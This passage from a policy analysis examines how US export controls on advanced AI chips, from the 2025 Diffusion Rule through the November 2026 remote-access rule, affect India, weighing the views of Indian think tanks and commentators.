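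The economist Ajay Shah reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, published in the newspaper Business Standard, he argued that India's growth depends on exporting services, work its engineers can do on a client's computers in the United States. Indian companies could also rent computing from cloud providers abroad, or each import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. At Shah's price of $25,000 a chip, a company would have needed a licence only if it spent more than $42 million a year on H100s. For running finished models, Shah suggested Nvidia's H20, a cheaper chip that India could buy without restriction.

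Shah read the NVEU limit as one that all Indian companies would have to share, whereas Sahu and Rao correctly applied it to each company separately. Shah's conclusion was therefore, if anything, too cautious. In the press, Outlook Business and The Mainstream overstated the country cap by calling it an annual limit, which would have made it three times as large.

Shah's column also includes evidence against India that Shekhar's commentary had left out. It cites reports that an Indian company bought 1,100 Nvidia chips in Malaysia and resold them to Russia for a total of $300 million. At more than $270,000 each, these were probably servers containing several chips. The case involved only one company, and the hardware went to Russia rather than China, but it is a specific example of advanced AI hardware leaking through India. Shah thought that Indian action against such leaks would help more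 companies qualify as NVEUs.

### The case that the cap would bind

Business Standard took the opposite view in its editorial *GPU Restrictions* (2025), warning that the curbs could delay important projects because India relied on imported GPUs and would need years to build factories to make its own.

Chandak of IESA told the Press Trust of India that the controls "may not significantly impact India" in the short term, but that they would cause trouble for large deployments. According to Hsiao, Chandak said that data centres needing several hundred thousand GPUs might be delayed or scaled down, which would give global companies an advantage over Indian ones. This is compatible with what Sahu and Rao wrote about the IndiaAI Mission, because they were comparing the rule with a public programme, while Chandak was thinking about projects on the scale of Jamnagar.

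The American chip executive at Carnegie India's meeting predicted that India would soon reach the cap, partly because of growing demand for the newest chips to run models for large numbers of users and to power AI agents. The cap would have allowed fewer of those chips but the same amount of computing, so the executive was right only if India's demand for computing was about to rise steeply, and Chaudhuri and Mohanty give no forecast of such a rise. According to Hsiao, industry sources put India's entire stock in January 2025 at the equivalent of 25,000 advanced GPUs, so the basic cap alone would have let the country triple it.

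The executive's other reason was that the 7 percent ceiling could hold back American cloud companies with large Indian businesses. It might have, but India would not have reached the 50,000 cap any sooner, because those companies' chips did not count towards it. Shah saw the same ceiling as an opportunity, since a large American company that added 100,000 chips a year worldwide could put 7,000 of them in India.

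### What would have decided it

For the IndiaAI Mission alone, the evidence favours Sahu and Rao. The mission's suppliers could have met its targets under the rule, though they might have needed some licences if they had bought only the newest chips. *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) gives the same assessment of the initial 10,000 GPUs.

With NVEU status, Reliance could have installed about 127,000 GB200 chips by 2027, enough for a data centre of roughly 270 megawatts. That would have been very large by the standards of early 2025, but only about a quarter of the 1 gigawatt planned for Jamnagar. Without that status, Reliance would have had to compete with every other large Indian buyer for one small allowance.

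A lack of electricity might have limited Reliance's project before the caps did. Participants at Carnegie India's meeting complained of poor power distribution and a shortage of transformers, and thought small nuclear reactors would take six or seven years. If Reliance could power only 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, an NVEU allocation would have been enough.

The two sides also disagreed about where Indian users' chips needed to be. Shah was content for them to rent machines overseas, which is sensible for an exporter of software services. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the IndiaAI Mission was meant to "ensure the tech sovereignty of India", and renting a cluster in Virginia or Singapore does little for that. The H20 could have met some of the demand at home. It does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H100's speed but has faster memory, so it is much better at running models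 than at training them.

Even a cap that nobody had reached could have put investors off. Sahu and Rao pointed out that BIS had set no limits for the years after 2027, which made it hard for Indian companies to plan. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* later argued that Indian companies still had ways to get all the chips they needed, but that the rule would have reduced future flows of capital and talent.

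## ORF's views and US policy after the rule was rescinded

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. *From Diffusion to Discretion* (Pradhan 2025), a brief for the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) in New Delhi, reports that BIS called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies, held back innovation, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries, but in July Pradhan still found no clear account of what it would contain.

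BIS stopped enforcing the rule after the announcement, but did not publish the regulation that formally removed it until November 2026. India's cap therefore remained in law for eighteen months without being enforced. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was still issuing guidance on the scope of its non-enforcement policy. The policy did not cover chips for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, because the licence requirement for those chips was older than the rule.

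### The guidance on Huawei and diversion

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips, whose production BIS considered a violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from knowingly dealing in goods involved in such a violation, so a data centre in India that used Ascend chips without BIS's permission could face US penalties.

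Another document warned that suppliers, including cloud companies, might need a licence if they knew their chips would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. The third listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, such as a sudden jump in orders or a customer that had never bought chips before 2022.

The Huawei guidance probably deprived Indian companies of little computing power. The Takshashila Institution put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the guidance weakened a bargain Yadav and Sarma had proposed a month earlier, in which countries would remove Chinese suppliers in exchange for a better export status. Washington was now threatening penalties for using Huawei's AI chips without offering anything for giving them up.

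### Bean's warning

In June 2025, Jeffrey Bean responded to the rescission in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, written for ORF America, where he manages the technology policy programme. He agreed with critics that the rule was too broad, too rigid and hard to enforce, and that it could have pushed partners towards Chinese suppliers. He also thought the rule was "totally incongruent" with the AI infrastructure roadmap that the United States and India had promised in February.

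Even so, Bean wrote only that the rescission "may appear a respite" for Tier 2 countries such as India. He expected Washington to go back to considering large chip sales country by country. The Commerce Department would then need a great deal of staff time to negotiate a series of agreements and enforce each one, and American companies would still have high compliance costs. Chinese companies could also keep renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, a problem the Biden administration had tried to address with the rule. Bean noted reports that Trump's officials disagreed about how to handle sales and cloud access.

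Bean's main example was the set of deals Trump announced on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Humain, a Saudi AI company, was to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips and work with AMD, another American chip designer, in a $10 billion collaboration. The United Arab Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia GPUs a year through 2027. Some were for G42, which was planning a 5-gigawatt site, and others were for data centres run by Microsoft and Oracle.

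If those GPUs were only as powerful as H100s, the Emirates would have received ten times India's three-year licensed allowance every year. If they were B200s, the figure would have been about 23 times. Bean attributed the Gulf deals to plentiful energy, land and investment capital, which he presumed had outweighed any concerns about human rights. The terms on Chinese access were not public.

Delivery was slower than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). That is 7 percent of what the Emirates alone had hoped to buy in a year. The Emirates had also accepted conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and had promised to invest about $1.4 trillion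 in American energy and AI projects over a decade. That pledge is roughly a third of India's annual GDP, so India could hardly have matched it.

### Why India did not need a Gulf-style deal

Bean discusses India and the Gulf states together because the rule had put them all in Tier 2, but rescinding it affected them differently. The United States had required licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023, so those countries went back to needing US approval. India had not needed a licence before January 2025 and did not need one after the rescission. Indian companies could order the chips if they could pay for them and get enough electricity to run them.

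The first part of Bean's warning therefore applies less to India than to the Gulf. A staff shortage at BIS can delay a licence for G42, but it doesn't affect Reliance, which doesn't have to apply for one. However, India had no agreement protecting this access, and Washington could change the rules again.

The Takshashila Institution was more optimistic than Bean. It considered the rescission good for India's strategic autonomy. It had worried less about chip numbers than about the rule's effect on "global capability centres", the Indian offices where multinational companies do engineering and other skilled work. If India had reached its cap, these offices might have been unable to get chips, and their owners might have moved advanced projects to Tier 1 countries. This concern is in some tension with Takshashila's view that the caps were far above Indian demand, but companies choosing where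 to put a research centre might have worried about the caps years before India reached them.

Takshashila also concluded that the government should reconsider buying computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, since companies could now get all the chips they needed. The government instead roughly doubled the number of GPUs in the programme over the following year. Takshashila's advice makes sense if export controls were the main reason for the programme, but the mission also existed to give researchers and start-ups cheaper computing, which they needed whether or not the US capped chip exports.

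Pradhan's view was closer to Bean's. The sudden rescission had left importers uncertain, and Pradhan expected Washington to keep setting conditions according to its relations with a country and its confidence in that country's monitoring. The brief describes a shift from fixed national quotas towards a system based on intelligence and monitoring, in which countries could buy freely as long as they prevented or reported diversion.

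Both Indian institutes were wary of the Chip Security Act, a pair of bills introduced in Congress in May 2025. The bills would require advanced chips to include location verification and exporters to report diversion or tampering. Pradhan expected higher costs, while Takshashila also objected to the surveillance of friendly countries. Bean's comment does not mention the bills, although location checks might reduce the enforcement work that worried him.

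### US policy from July 2025 to June 2026

The Trump administration's first replacement for the rule was an order, signed by Trump on 23 July 2025, to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data centres, models, security and applications sold together. The order accompanied the administration's AI Action Plan, on which Yadav and Sarma had submitted their recommendations.

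The Commerce Department did not ask for proposals until March 2026. It gave groups led by American companies 90 days from 1 April to submit export packages. Some groups would keep a complete package ready for any buyer, and others would form for a single deal. Fudan University argues that this let Washington influence AI infrastructure abroad by choosing the suppliers, without reviewing every sale. Indian companies could benefit as customers, but the programme gave them no special right to chips.

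Meanwhile, the administration relaxed some controls on China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Nvidia's H200 was eligible, subject to conditions including third-party testing and a limit on sales volume. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so the US government was now willing to consider letting Chinese companies buy the class of chip it had used to measure India's cap a year earlier.

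India's diplomatic position improved in February 2026, when it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. The US had launched the group two months earlier without India. Membership gave India a regular place in the group's discussions but did not exempt it from export controls.

Reports in early March 2026 then showed how quickly the respite could end. BIS had drafted a rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with conditions that depended on the size of the purchase. Fudan University describes three levels, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

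| Size of purchase | Reported requirement | Indian example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 GB300s (about 3,800 H100s) | Simplified exemption, probably with checks on the buyer | A university or start-up buying a few hundred GPUs |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | US government clearance before a licence application | A large commercial data centre |
| Over 200,000 (about 758,000 H100s) | Security assurances from the host government, and matching investment in American AI | Jamnagar at 1 gigawatt |

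The Indian examples and the conversions to H100s are estimates based on the same TPP ratings as before. Small buyers could have bought more than the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption allowed. Reliance would have had no fixed limit, but New Delhi would have had to negotiate on its behalf and someone would have had to invest in the United States. For a project of that size, these terms closely resembled the Gulf arrangement Bean had described.

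Chipmakers' shares fell on the news. A White House official told the news site Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's views on export controls, and on 13 March the White House budget office listed it as withdrawn. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help stop chips leaking but called its worldwide licence requirements "overly broad". He suspected the administration wanted the requirements as leverage over allies. Shekhar had similarly complained that the Diffusion Rule was too broad.

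Washington also restricted frontier models in June 2026. Unrestricted access to chips does not solve that problem for India, because a company with a full data centre still needs a model to run. The restrictions make Yadav and Sarma's concern for open-weight models look more practical than it did in April 2025, since companies can keep running a model they have already downloaded.

### The November 2026 rule and India's present position

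On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the worldwide licence requirement and, with it, the legal basis for India's cap. The new regulation does not name India. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion.

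The regulation also restores the earlier licence requirements for BIS country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. India is in none of them. BIS removed it from D:4 in 2011 and in 2018 added it to A:5, a group of partners that can receive many controlled goods more easily. As of December 2026, an ordinary Indian company can therefore import any quantity of advanced AI chips for use in India without a destination-based licence, though controls on particular buyers and uses still apply.

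One of those controls is new and covers the cloud access that Bean had warned about. It requires a licence if a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million TPP across a data centre and any others linked to it. That works out at

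12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 333 B200s. An Indian cloud company could cross this line with one fairly ordinary Chinese customer. The control also applies if the data centre takes on that customer after the chips have arrived, and companies already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

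Bean was right about this gap, which the US government took a year and a half to close. His remark about disagreement within the administration also looks sound. According to a BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Agencies do not usually credit other departments with writing their regulations when they announce them.

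Indian companies expanding abroad now have a disadvantage they would not have at home. An Indian cloud company needs a licence to put advanced chips in Singapore or Malaysia, while a company with an American headquarters or parent does not, as long as the exporter reports the sale. This new exemption excludes Indian companies, as the old UVEU status did.

India could also lose its exemption from licensing. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and says it may respond with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Singapore is on the list although it was a founding member of Pax Silica, so India can't rely on membership for protection. An Indian company reportedly bought Nvidia hardware in Malaysia and resold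 it to Russia, which could count against India, especially if there were more such cases.

BIS also kept worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so it can legally impose new controls on chips going to India. The regulation is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

### ORF America's 2026 compact

In early 2026, before India hosted an international AI summit in February, ORF America published a much longer set of proposals, the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington organisation that works on technology competition with China. Bean helped prepare the compact, which followed four days of meetings in Washington and Delhi with more than 120 experts. Unlike the signed commentaries of 2025, it presents its recommendations as those of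 the two organisations.

Kenneth Juster, a former US ambassador to India, and Mathew Oommen, the group chief executive of Jio Platforms, chaired the discussions. Jio is part of Reliance, the largest donor to ORF in New Delhi. Contributors included people from AMD and Microsoft Research India. Several of these companies could gain from the report's infrastructure proposals, though nothing in it shows that they determined its recommendations.

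The compact hardly discusses export limits, since India no longer faced any in practice. Under the compact, the two governments would identify American and Indian technology that could be exported together, including data centres, cloud services and models, and deploy it in India and other partner countries. A list of validated companies would get faster procurement. Indian companies could take part in projects in third countries, as in Yadav and Sarma's idea of a conditional UVEU status, but the compact does not propose changing any licence requirement to make that possible.

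The compact's most specific proposal on chips is a programme to send used American GPUs to India. Data centres in the United States replace their hardware often, and the compact suggests refurbishing A100s and H100s that are three to five years old for uses such as education and agriculture. American owners would earn money from machines they no longer wanted, and Indian users would get cheaper computing.

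The Diffusion Rule would have made this awkward because it counted a used H100 the same as a new one, so 50,000 of them would have filled India's licensed allowance. Now the main obstacle is probably electricity. H100s need more of it than B200s for the same work, since a B200 does more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic for about 40 percent more power. Used chips make most sense where the purchase price matters more than the power bill, such as at a university that runs small models for part of the day.

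ORF America and SCSP also write that successful cooperation on semiconductors "will require India to improve" its rules on foreign investment and export controls. In early 2025, ORF's writers had said much less about India's own controls, although doubts about them were probably one reason for its Tier 2 status. The compact proposes a website where companies could find both countries' export control and investment rules, but no detailed reforms. The website would help exporters who want to follow the rules, but it wouldn't strengthen enforcement.

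### Which of the 2025 proposals survived

| Proposal of early 2025 | 2026 compact | US policy by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict countries on evidence of evasion (Shekhar) | Absent | Closer: five countries listed for diversion risk |
| Raise limits for trusted Tier 2 buyers (Yadav and Sarma) | Absent | No cap on India |
| Let Tier 2 companies build in several countries (Yadav and Sarma) | Joint exports with validated companies | Not adopted |
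| Protect open-weight models (Yadav and Sarma) | Absent | BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights |
| Share data in return for support (Shekhar) | Data-sharing framework, not tied to chips | No general exchange of this kind |
| Build a shared computing cluster (Yadav and Sarma) | Absent; used GPUs for India instead | Not adopted |

Shekhar would have mixed feelings about the change in the first row. Washington now restricts five countries instead of about 150, but one of them is Brazil, which Shekhar had named beside India as a country that deserved American help. Shekhar also demanded evidence that a country had helped an adversary, but BIS acts on the risk of diversion, a lower standard.

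There is no sign that ORF's writers caused the changes in US policy that they had wanted. Nvidia and several foreign governments, which had far more influence in Washington, had made the same criticisms. The administration's later choices also follow its own commercial aims more closely than any ORF proposal. It asked the Emirates for investment, and it reserved the easiest terms in the five listed countries for American companies.
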